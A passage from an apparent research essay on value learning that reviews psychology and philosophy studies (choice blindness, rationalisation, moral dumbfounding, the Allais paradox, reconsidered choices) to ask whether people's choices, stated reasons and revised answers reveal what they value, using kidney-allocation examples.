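Flanigan and Si propose priority-aware learning. The person first describes in words how the rule should and shouldn't behave, and the learner translates each priority into a formula. The person then compares options and explains their choices. The learner estimates the weights from the comparisons and reinterprets earlier answers whenever an explanation brings up a new priority. A learner that included the respondent's concern for shares would not treat the two answers as favouritism. The perfectly balanced case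 would still require questions about whole rules, such as "Would you rather the parcels went to one neighbour or were split?" The proposal is untested, and much could go wrong in turning "treat people fairly" into a formula.

### Letting people say they can't decide

Flanigan and Si also analysed 20 interviews in which people each talked through three kidney comparisons. In 18 of the interviews, people showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or calling the choice difficult. One person said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

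They simulated 40 sets of weights on five features of the candidates to see how forcing people to choose affects a learner. When the simulated people were undecided, they tossed a coin, followed their most important priority, or chose the candidate most like themselves. The learner treated every answer as an ordinary noisy choice, and its estimates of the weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Its decisions were still good on average, losing at most 2.6% of the difference between the best and worst options. But in the worst single case the loss was between 17% and 39%, and it was largest when people favoured candidates like themselves.

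Allowing people to report indecision reduced error substantially. In one setting with a moderate amount of indecision, a learner that used these reports had an error of 0.014 after 100 questions, on a scale that goes up to 2. A learner that discarded undecided answers had an error of 0.34. A learner that forced people to choose had an error of 0.16, even though the people behaved exactly as it assumed. An undecided answer narrows down the weights because it means that the two sides nearly balance or that neither has much support, whereas a choice shows only which side is ahead.

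The simulated people always knew when they were undecided and reported it honestly, apart from some noise. Real respondents may press the "can't decide" button to avoid the effort of thinking, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. The simulations also left out priorities that concern a whole rule. How much of the gain would remain with real people is therefore uncertain, but the button is easy to add.

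### Neither better, worse nor equal

Suppose the respondent who can't choose between their mother and 1,000 strangers hears that there are really 1,001 strangers. If the two options had been exactly equal in their eyes, the extra life should settle the matter:

if A = B and A⁺ is better than A, then A⁺ is better than B

If two options were equal, a small improvement to one would settle the choice between them. For many people facing a hard case, it would not, so the options were not equal to begin with. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Some conclude that such options are incomparable. Ruth Chang argues that they are comparable but *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

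Chang's best-known example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and a slightly more creative Mozart would not clearly surpass Michelangelo. But Mozart is plainly more creative than a terrible sculptor, and we can imagine that sculptor improving little by little until he is as creative as Michelangelo. It would be odd if one of these small steps made him impossible to compare with Mozart.

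One reply is that the person just doesn't know which option is better. A hiker who can't tell which of two distant hills is higher still won't be able to tell after someone adds a stone to one of them, but the hills have definite heights. Another reply, associated with the philosopher John Broome, is that "better" is vague, like "bald". There may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, and explaining this doesn't require a new category between bald and not bald. Chang answers that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by decree and lose nothing, whereas a coin toss between one's mother and the strangers would leave something unresolved. That matches how such choices feel, but the feeling may only reflect the stakes. Whether a gravely injured patient still counts as alive could also be a borderline case, and nobody would settle that lightly.

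Whichever view is right, a learner shouldn't record a tie. The dispute matters more when the learner is deciding whether to keep asking questions. If the respondent is ignorant of their own ranking, more information or thought may reveal it. If "better" is vague or the options are on a par, there is no ranking to discover, though the respondent may still create one by committing to a side. Flanigan and Si's model fits the ignorance view most naturally, because it assigns a lead of exactly 0.05 even to a person in conflict, and Chang would deny that any such number exists.

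### What to record

The learner can use the small-improvement argument as a test. It can add a year to the life that patient B would gain and ask again. Someone who finds the patients equal should now choose B, while someone who is torn will often remain torn. Along with the other checks, this suggests different records for different people:

| State | Typical signs | What to record |
|---|---|---|
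| No opinion | Chooses "no opinion" when it is available; doesn't mind who decides | No preference, and no evidence about the weights |
| Opinion made while answering | The answer changes with the wording or the form of the question | Each answer with its exact wording, the considerations mentioned, and a wide range for their weights |
| Unresolved conflict | Can't decide; a small improvement doesn't help; minds who decides | The considerations on each side and how strongly the person holds them, but no ranking |
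| Equal options | A small improvement settles it | A tie |

In the simulations, information about whether an undecided person was indifferent or in conflict barely helped the learner. But the difference matters when a system acts for someone. If the person is indifferent, the system can choose the cheaper or quicker option without asking them. If they are in conflict, it should ask them again when the real choice arrives and look for an option that respects both of their priorities.

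If the person is unconscious, somebody else still has to choose. The system can tell the family or the doctors what the person cared about on each side, and that they had not decided. If an old questionnaire forced the person to pick "A", the system should not present that answer as their wish.

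## Whether stated reasons are the ones that produced the judgement

Premise 5 is that the reasons a person gives are the ones that produced the answer. Suppose the respondent chooses patient A and explains, "A would gain more years." A learner that stores this sentence may be relying on any of three claims:

- **Cause:** the respondent chose A because of the extra years.
- **Endorsement:** the respondent thinks, on reflection, that extra years should count.
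- **Prediction:** the respondent will tend to favour whoever would gain more years in other cases too.

A stated reason can be the cause of a person's answer, a reason they endorse, or a predictor of their other answers, and each of these can be true without the others. Suppose someone rejects patient B and says, "B drinks." The drinking did decide it, but the person is ashamed to hear themselves say so and ignores drinking from then on. Their reason caused the answer, but they don't endorse it and it won't predict their other answers.

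Someone else chooses A because B's drinking put them off, but says the reason is that years of life should decide. They sincerely believe this, but it will predict their other answers poorly because drinking will decide those too.

A third person repeats a hospital leaflet's phrase about gaining the most years. They actually chose A out of sympathy for the younger patient, and would reject the leaflet's principle if they thought about it. But younger patients usually have more years to gain, so the phrase predicts this person's choices well.

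Researchers can test whether a respondent endorses a stated reason by asking, and whether the reason predicts other judgements by presenting new cases. It is harder to test whether the reason caused the judgement. Researchers can remove A's extra years and see whether the answer changes, but a change would show only that the years influenced the respondent, not that the respondent's conscious thought about them did.

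### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) contains the classic evidence against the claim that people's stated reasons produced their judgements. In one study, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

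In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising that pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Yet when explaining their answers, students almost never mentioned the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

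Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain a choice by applying a theory about what usually causes such choices, not by remembering how they made it. If so, a stranger with the same theory should explain the choice just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a file about an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then judged the applicant and reported how much each detail had influenced them.

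Participants' reports about what influenced their judgement of the woman's intelligence correlated 0.94 with the real effects. The correlations were −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic they thought she would be, and 0.11 for how flexible. Other people, who never saw the file and only guessed how such details would affect them, were about as accurate on all four judgements. So even when a person's explanation is correct, it may be a guess that anyone could have made.

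By this standard, a learner finds out little about a respondent from the reason "A would gain more years", because most strangers would have guessed it. The reason "B has held out for seven years and can probably hold out longer" is more informative. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people have private knowledge of what they were paying attention to and trying to do, and an unusual reason is more likely to be based on that knowledge.

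Each of Nisbett and Bellows's correlations covers only five details and uses group averages, so it can't show whether any one woman misreported her reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledge that the factor they varied may have been only one of several causes. For example, a student may have said "Tide" both because of the word pair and because their mother used it.

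Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, argues that the shoppers may have been behaving rationally, because the interviewer had asked them an impossible question and they could not know that the experimenters were comparing positions. Even if the shoppers were rational, their explanations need not be true. Similarly, a respondent who finds two kidney patients equally deserving may produce a reason because the researcher expects one.

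### Arguing for the opposite view

People sometimes fail to notice that they have been given something they didn't choose, which researchers call choice blindness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the original experiment, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the picture. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other face. Participants missed the switch at the time in 87% of these trials, and some gave reasons that were true only of the face they had rejected.

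Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated topical issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. A slip of paper with some of the original statements then stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that governments should be *forbidden* to monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that they should be *permitted* to. After this switch, participants read out and explained three of their answers.

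Participants faced two reversals each and corrected 47% of them, either on the spot or by saying afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. The accepted reversals moved people's ratings by 4.4 points on average, so many of these people had not started near neutral. Even when the original rating was at one end of the scale, about a third of the reversals went unnoticed. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing reversals than others.

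Three raters then read transcripts of the explanations, without knowing the original answers, and estimated how strongly each speaker agreed with the statement. For unaltered statements, their estimates correlated at 0.59 with the speaker's rating. For accepted reversals, they correlated at 0.71 with the reversed position. People therefore defended the reversed positions at least as recognisably as the ones they had expressed. A learner can't conclude from a fluent explanation that fits the answer that the reason came first.

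The explanations people gave for unaltered answers may still have been true. Someone who cares about both privacy and safety can sincerely cite either, depending on which side they think they took. In that case, the person defending a reversed answer cited a consideration they do hold, though it didn't decide their original rating. Participants may also have trusted the answers on the page over their own memory, especially because the experimenter summed up each altered answer in a question beginning "so you do agree that". Hall and colleagues tried to make corrections easy by promising not to judge anyone's opinions and setting no time limit.

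Hall and colleagues resist the obvious interpretation that the participants had no real attitudes, which would make this a failure of premise 4, because it would imply that half the Swedish population has no articulated view on the most visible moral issues of the day. They also think the result is a problem for the theory that moral judgements are gut feelings with arguments added later. If people had such feelings, the reversed statements should have felt wrong.

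*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that other researchers have replicated choice blindness in a variety of domains, and that people can come to like the swapped-in option more within seconds. If a value-learning system records "B" by mistake and asks the respondent to explain, it may receive a persuasive case for B and leave the respondent more favourable to B.

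### People who cannot give a reason

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues went further and argued that people can hold firm moral judgements without any reason for them. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes their experiment with students at the University of Virginia. One story, the Heinz dilemma, set the wrong of stealing against the need to save a loved one's life. Others concerned cannibalism and incest between a brother and sister. The experimenters also dipped a sterilised cockroach in juice and invited students to drink it, and invited them to sign away their souls.

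Haidt and colleagues expected students to weigh considerations in the Heinz dilemma, but to reject the other acts immediately and then struggle to explain why. The incest story rules out the usual objections because the siblings use contraception, keep the sex secret and suffer no harm. Many students condemned the siblings anyway, gave reasons that the story had already excluded, and kept their judgement when the interviewer pointed this out. Haidt and colleagues call this moral dumbfounding.

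Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, objected that the students did have reasons. In their own experiments, many participants didn't accept the story's premise that the siblings' behaviour was harmless. Others thought it wrong simply because it broke a norm against incest. Once Royzman and colleagues excluded everyone who accepted one of these reasons, almost no dumbfounded participants remained.

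McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020) replied in *Reasons or Rationalizations* that accepting a reason from a researcher's list doesn't show that a person's judgement rests on it. Their stricter test also required participants to mention the reason unprompted and apply it consistently elsewhere. Few people met all the requirements for the harm-based reason, and dumbfounding reappeared. The dispute is partly about which claim matters, since Royzman and colleagues showed that participants endorsed the reason, while McHugh and colleagues also wanted evidence that it predicted their judgements. Neither result establishes what caused the original judgement.

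The usual measure has the same limitation. In *Just wrong?*, which looks for dumbfounding in non-Western samples, participants read three counterarguments and eventually choose between saying that nothing is wrong, that the act is wrong but they can't think of a reason, and that it is wrong and they can give a valid reason. The second answer counts as dumbfounding. But someone who chose it may have condemned the siblings because such relationships usually hurt people, then given up that reason when told that this one didn't. The reason could still have caused their judgement even though it failed to justify it.

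The finding may not fully extend to choices between kidney patients. *Moral judgment as information processing* notes that most evidence of people reasoning towards a favoured conclusion concerns judgements about themselves, whereas moral judgements are typically disinterested, though they can still bias later reasoning. The respondent probably has less motive to rationalise a choice between two strangers than one that involves their brother. In either case, a learner should accept "I can't say why" as an answer, because pressing for a reason may only encourage the respondent to invent one.

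### Thinking aloud

Most of these experiments asked people to explain a judgement they had already made. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that thinking aloud while choosing is different, because respondents only have to voice thoughts they are already having. One might say, "Twenty years, that's a lot... but seven years waiting... no, twenty." A respondent who is asked "Why did you choose A?" must also work out what caused the choice, and may rely on a general theory of why people make such choices. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this distinction. Their conclusion concerned questions asked seconds or minutes after a choice, and they said their studies did not show that people could *never* report accurately.

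Talking through a problem may change how a person thinks about it. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested this in a meta-analysis of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants in total, that compared people who spoke while doing a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (r = −0.03, where 0 means no difference), though people took longer. Having to describe or explain their thoughts did change people's performance, generally for the better.

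This is good evidence that explaining is a different activity from thinking aloud. But the analysis measured how well people performed, and the kidney question has no correct answer to score. Unchanged performance also doesn't show that the spoken thoughts are complete. A shopper who thought aloud would probably never have said "this pair is on the right", because the position could influence the choice without the shopper thinking about it.

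If a think-aloud trace shows the respondent mentioning A's extra years before choosing, they can't have invented that consideration afterwards to defend the choice. But it could still have had no effect on the choice, and the actual reason could have gone unspoken.

### When giving reasons changes the answer

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, found that explaining a preference can change it. They had students taste five strawberry jams that experts for *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for students who didn't analyse their reasons. Wilson and Schooler argue that people who analyse their reasons focus on features that are easy to put into words, which may not be the ones that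 matter to them, and then adjust their ratings to fit.

Whether the unanalysed ratings were better depends on the standard. Agreement with experts is a reasonable measure of the quality of jam, but a student who likes runny jam isn't making a mistake. In 1993, Wilson and other colleagues instead measured how satisfied people were with a poster they had chosen to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons before choosing were less satisfied a few weeks later. This is better evidence that giving reasons had led people away from what they wanted.

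Neither standard fits the kidney case easily. There are no agreed experts on how much a year of waiting should count, and the respondent won't live with the result and find out whether they like it. The jam experiment still gives a reason for caution, because asking for reasons could make respondents give more weight to whatever is easiest to put into words. "Twenty years against ten" is easier to say than a vague sense that B has been let down. To check for this effect, a researcher could ask some respondents to explain before choosing and others only afterwards, and compare how many in each group choose A.

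### Stated weights and fitted weights

If stated reasons are accurate, they should match the pattern in a person's choices. Nisbett and Wilson discuss studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers who said how much weight they gave to various indicators. Researchers compared these weights with the ones that best fitted the experts' judgements. They found serious discrepancies, but nearly all the studies showed some correspondence. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this correspondence to training, because the experts knew the rules they were supposed to follow and could have recited them without introspection.

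Keswani and colleagues made a similar comparison in their 2025 kidney study, for people with no such training. The 132 participants who completed all five sessions scored each patient feature from −3 to 3 for its influence on their decisions. They also ranked the features and could describe their strategy in words. Keswani and colleagues compared these reports with each feature's share of importance in the person's fitted model.

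The gap between stated scores and fitted importance differed between groups of participants, though only just significantly (p = 0.05). It was apparently largest among people whose answers were most stable. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people relied on very few features but said several mattered. The groups did not differ significantly in how well their rankings, or the features they mentioned in their own words, matched the models fitted to their answers.

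Part of the gap in scores could come from the rating scale. Suppose a participant's fitted model puts 80% of the weight on years of life and 20% on waiting time, while the participant rates years at 3, waiting at 2, and dependents and drinking at 1 each. As shares of the total, these ratings are 43%, 29%, 14% and 14%, far from the model's weights. But the participant ranks the two main features in the right order, and may use dependents and drinking only to break ties. Tie-breakers have little effect on a model fitted to 60 choices, so the participant's report could be more accurate than the model.

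The comparison also doesn't show whether participants had any special insight into their own choices. Showing that would require what Nisbett and Wilson call a causal theory control, which checks whether a person's report matches their own model better than it matches other people's models, or better than a stranger's guess does. Participants also gave their reports only after about 300 comparisons, when they may have remembered a general policy better than any particular decision.

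### Learning from one's own answer

In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that a reason invented after an action can still contain information. Cushman defines rationalisation as constructing, after an action, the beliefs and desires that would have made it rational. People then often adopt these beliefs and desires as their own. This can be worthwhile because actions come not only from good reasoning or error, but also from instincts, habits and social norms, which evolution, experience and culture have shaped to be useful.

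In Fiji, for example, a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood. Most of it is toxic and especially risky for infants, but many mothers avoid it only because of the taboo. If one of these mothers asks herself why she avoids it, she might conclude that she does so because it is dangerous. That was not her reason, since she did not believe it was dangerous when she refused the food. Her new belief about the seafood is still largely correct, and she can use it to decide not to feed the same fish to a sick relative.

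Cushman compares rationalisation to inferring another person's beliefs and desires from what they do:

P(desires, beliefs | action) ∝ P(action | desires, beliefs) × P(desires, beliefs)

Suppose the respondent is 60% confident that they care most about years of life and 40% confident that they care most about waiting. They expect to choose A with probability 0.9 if they care most about years and 0.3 if they care most about waiting. After seeing that they chose A, their confidence that they care most about years should rise to (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 82%. A value learner that observes the choice does the same calculation. If the respondent's stated reason is just the result of this inference, it adds little evidence beyond the choice, and a learner that counts both as independent evidence will be overconfident.

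Hypothetical questions can help people discover the reasons behind their judgements. In his response to commentators, Cushman discusses a study in which people imagined that friendly aliens had offered to take them travelling through the universe if they never returned to Earth. Most were confident of their answers, and many thought they had learned something about themselves, such as that they valued personal relationships more than they had realised. They seem to have found their reasons by noticing their own reactions, but they may only have told themselves a plausible story about those reactions.

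Stafford doubts that the effect Cushman wants to explain is as strong as Cushman suggests. In one of Cushman's main examples, experimenters tricked people into thinking they had chosen a particular holiday destination, and people then liked it more. Stafford calculates that the largest change was about 0.07 points on a six-point scale. This is a fair criticism of claims that rationalisation transforms people's preferences. It applies less to choice blindness, where people didn't need to change their attitudes much to argue for the wrong side.

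Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka reply to Cushman that rationalisation can be useful because it makes beliefs less accurate. Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, also replying to Cushman, argue that the main function of rationalisation is to protect people's reputations. They cite an experiment in which having to justify a choice made participants in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise option, and participants in the United States less likely to. In each place, people moved towards what others would find easier to accept. If the respondent does the same, their reasons may be better evidence of what their community approves of than of what they value.

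Cushman uses "improvement" to mean that people's beliefs and desires serve their biological fitness better, and he leaves philosophers to decide whether that is the kind of improvement they want. A habit of favouring one's own group could be useful in this sense, and someone who noticed it in their kidney choices might turn it into a principle or be appalled by it. Cushman's theory, if right, explains how they could discover the habit, but it is one of their values only if they endorse it.

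### What a reason is good for if it was not the cause

A stated reason can help predict a respondent's other choices even if it didn't produce the original one. Suppose the respondent chose patient A because A appeared on the right of the screen, and only afterwards came up with the reason "A would gain more years". The learner can test whether that reason predicts other choices by presenting ten new pairs in which the patient with more to gain has waited less, with the sides switched at random. If the respondent favours the patient with more to gain in at least nine pairs, the reason predicts well, since someone tossing a coin would do that only about once in 100 attempts. This test is enough if the learner only needs to forecast choices.

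Stating a reason may make it a better predictor of a person's later choices. Altay and Mercier point out that people who justify themselves to others commit themselves to acting on the same values in future, and can lose their good reputation if they don't. A respondent who says they chose a patient because that patient had more years to gain therefore has a motive to keep choosing such patients, even if that reason didn't decide the first case. The motive will be weaker in private, so a reason given to an interviewer may predict public choices better than anonymous ones.

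For a system that acts for an unconscious patient, it is more useful to know which reasons the patient endorsed than which ones produced the patient's answers. Even if screen position caused an answer, it would be perverse to let it influence a decision about a new treatment. The system should use the considerations the patient accepted on reflection, provided the patient didn't offer them just to have something to tell an interviewer. Premise 5 is therefore the wrong requirement for this purpose, since a reason that didn't produce the original answer can still be a good guide to what the patient would want. A hospital writing a policy can likewise use reasons that respondents endorse without knowing which ones influenced their answers.

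The difficult case is a respondent who says that drinking should not count against a patient but consistently chooses the patient who drinks less. A system that only predicts choices should predict that this pattern will continue. But if the system acts on the respondent's behalf, it has to deal with evidence of two conflicting attitudes, and the record doesn't show whether the respondent would rather correct the choices or give up the principle. If the respondent is available, the system should show them the conflict and ask which they would change.

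## Answers revised after reflection

Suppose the system shows the respondent that their choices conflict with their principle about drinking. They can change the choices, give up the principle or leave both alone. A reconsidered answer is the one a person gives after seeing a conflict like this among their answers or principles and having the chance to revise.

Premise 6 is that reasoning brought the answer nearer to what the person values. Reconsidered answers are a natural way to test this, because the person has more to base an answer on than when they first replied. Experiments can show which way people revise their answers and whether they keep the new ones. Whether a revised answer better reflects what they value is partly a philosophical question.

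### How Savage changed his mind

The best-known case of reconsideration is that of the statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to found modern decision theory. The economist Maurice Allais had devised two choices between gambles. In the version in Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
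| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3, as many people do. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he picks from a pair, so they give him no reason to prefer either. Savage's own theory included this idea as the sure-thing principle. Without those tickets, the choice between 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between 3 and 4. Savage switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and wrote, "I have corrected an error." He admitted he still felt drawn to his original choices.

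Savage had a theory to defend, and Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, tested whether other people would revise their answers as he had. They gave 29 people similar problems with imaginary stakes, had them read an argument for the position they had not taken, and let them choose again. Violations of the principle persisted. In a second experiment, participants read arguments for both sides before choosing. They found the argument against the principle more compelling, yet in the Allais problem most of them then chose as the principle requires. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, call this result puzzling.

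Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated the test with 147 people and real stakes in *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, and violations again persisted after people read the argument for the principle. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, point out that in both studies the violations became systematic only after people had read the arguments. So thinking about a principle can lead people away from it as well as towards it, and a learner can't assume that hearing the case for consistency will make a person more consistent.

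### Letting people revise the principle too

An experimenter who argues for a principle may also be putting pressure on people to accept it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, avoided arguments and asked people which principles they wanted to follow. Their experiment had three stages:

1. Participants saw 18 rules, drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to make the choice themselves. Six rules were standard principles of decision theory, six were "control" rules that required the opposite, and six were meaningless.
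2. Participants chose between actual lotteries, in questions designed to make people break the principles.
3. Participants saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

Any of these decisions could determine what a participant earned, so nobody had a reason to endorse a rule just to look sensible.

One question offered a choice between a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $10. Another added a third lottery, a 20% chance of $7, which is plainly worse than a 20% chance of $10 but can make the $10 lottery look more attractive. One of the standard principles, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, rules out switching to the $10 lottery because the third was added. Nielsen and Rehbeck report that of the 18 people who had selected this principle and then broken it here, 15 changed their lottery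 choices, 3 left the conflict unresolved and none dropped the principle.

The 110 participants selected the standard principles about 85% of the time and the control rules about 10% of the time. When a selected rule conflicted with their choices, they responded as follows:

| Rule in conflict | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard principle (468 conflicts) | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
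| Control rule (124 conflicts) | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

Among people who resolved a conflict, 79% sided with a standard principle, but only 36% sided with a control rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of the standard principles are mistakes by the person's own standards. The lower figure for the control rules shows that participants weren't simply obeying whatever rule was on the screen. But 36% is high for rules that the researchers deliberately made unattractive. Whatever led people to change their choices to fit those rules, such as deference or confusion, probably also explains some of the revisions in favour of the standard principles.

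The conflicts that people left alone are also hard to interpret. In a version of the experiment where choosing for oneself cost $1, participants had more conflicts to review. They left 33% of the first conflicts unresolved and 65% of the last. Many participants were probably tired, so a learner shouldn't treat an unrevised conflict as a considered decision not to revise.

One participant said the choices that broke a rule were "the ones that troubled me most", and changed all of them to follow the rule. This person may have used the rules to settle questions on which they had no firm preference. In that case, the revised choices are constructed preferences, not corrections of earlier mistakes.

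Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested 500 people online with a single principle, independence, which is closely related to Savage's. Participants changed their choices to fit the principle in 31% of conflicts, and changed them to fit its opposite just as often. People who scored below average on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the principle, while high scorers were about equally likely to do either. This is only a correlation, but if revising towards the principle were a sign of careful thought, we would expect the opposite pattern.

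### Mistakes or considered refusals

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one principle at a time, so that people with many violations no longer counted for more than people with few. Participants corrected their choices to fit a standard principle significantly more often than to fit its opposite, the control rule, for only two of the six principles. These were the independence of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, which requires someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X to Z. For at least one of the other four, the test was weak because very few people had selected the control rule.

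Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Participants corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the control rule, so the effect is real but much smaller than in the laboratory. 51% of participants had initially selected the control rule, which suggests that many did not understand it or weren't paying attention. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people correct violations of simple principles because they can see them, but miss violations of complicated ones even when someone points them out. If so, a learner that shows a person a conflict should first check that the person understands why it is a conflict.

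In the 2026 version of their study, Herweg and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about the principles. They suspected that the control rules had made the standard principles look good by comparison, so they left them out. They let all 237 participants revisit all their choices, including those that already fitted the principles. They also used gambles in which breaking a principle might make sense. For example:

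| Numbers drawn | 18% of them | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first also offers a 42% chance of €9, compared with 38% for the second. In the last column, however, the first pays nothing and the second pays €30. Someone who dreads the regret of missing that €30 may prefer the second gamble even after seeing that its odds are worse.

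Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the principle and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting it and still breaking it. About a quarter of all cases met either definition, and of those, 30% were mistakes and 70% intentional.

These proportions depend on whom the researchers count. When Herweg and colleagues left out people who had not endorsed the principle at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each principle. "Intentional" also covers someone who never liked a principle, broke it without noticing and clicked through the review without changing anything. Still, in both experiments, some people sided with the principle and others with their choices. A learner therefore has to ask each person which one to keep, rather than correct the choices on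 their behalf.

### Coming back two to four weeks later

Benjamin and colleagues tested whether revisions last. They asked 596 Cornell students to choose between hypothetical retirement investments. The same choice appeared in several formats, for instance as a two-stage gamble and as a single gamble with the probabilities multiplied out. If a student chose differently in two formats, the program showed both choices and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. About half the reviews were placebos, in which the two choices matched. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students returned and repeated the procedure.

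These 237 students revised 46.0% of their inconsistent pairs to make them consistent but changed only 1.9% of the placebo pairs, so being asked to reconsider was not enough to make them change their answers. They showed 22.4% of the possible inconsistencies at the start and 8.4% at the end of the second session. The exception was the principle that a choice should not depend on whether the person passed up a safe investment to reach it. Students violated this principle about 14% of the time both before and after reflection, and some may have had good reason to think the two situations were different.

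Much of the improvement disappeared between the two sessions. For example, the average number of violations of transitivity fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session but had risen back to 0.8 at the start of the second. Most of the students saw different sums of money the second time, so they could not repeat remembered answers, but those who had learned a better way of choosing should have been able to apply it to the new sums.

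Reflection increased the coherence of students' answers much more than it increased agreement between their two sessions. Among students who saw the same sums in both sessions, 72.5% of first answers matched across the sessions, compared with 77.7% of revised answers. Reflection therefore removed about a fifth of the disagreement between sessions, while it removed nearly two-thirds of the inconsistency in the answers of all returning students. Benjamin and colleagues reasonably take the increase in agreement as evidence that students were moving towards the same preferences each time. Still, a learner that treats coherence as a sign that it has found someone's real preferences will be overconfident.

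When students explained their revisions, they called the original choice a mistake 45.7% of the time. Another 38.4% of the time, they said answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as endorsing the principle, since deliberation may have helped students understand their preferences. But someone who says their wants have changed isn't saying they were wrong about them before. If the learner is trying to find out what the person valued before the conversation, only the first answer is evidence of an error.

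### Moral cases and moral experts

Experiments on money may make reflection seem better at correcting mistakes than it is in moral cases. A student who sees the same gamble in two formats can discover an arithmetic mistake, but someone weighing seven years of waiting against ten years of life has no arithmetic to check.

Stanley and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind*, had people choose between two options in moral dilemmas, read reasons for their choice, reasons against it or both, and then choose again. People changed their decisions slightly more often after reading only opposing reasons than after reading only supporting ones, but most kept their original decision whatever they read. They also rated the reasons for their own side as better. Their first decision predicted their final one far better than the reasons they read did.

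Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's, despite the philosophers' training. They gave several hundred philosophers, along with other academics and members of the public, pairs of cases in different orders. One pair was the usual trolley problem and a version in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone into its path.

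The researchers then asked the philosophers about general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, which says that causing harm as a side effect can be permissible when causing the same harm as a means would not be. The order of the earlier cases also affected which principles they endorsed. The philosophers seem to have fitted their principles to the answers they had just given. This is a problem for any method that treats agreement between someone's principles and judgements as a sign that both are right, because the order of the questions can influence both.

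In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case before answering. This didn't reduce the order effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had already held a stable opinion about it.

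### Three accounts of better reflection

Philosophers have proposed several ways to define the kind of reflection whose results should count.

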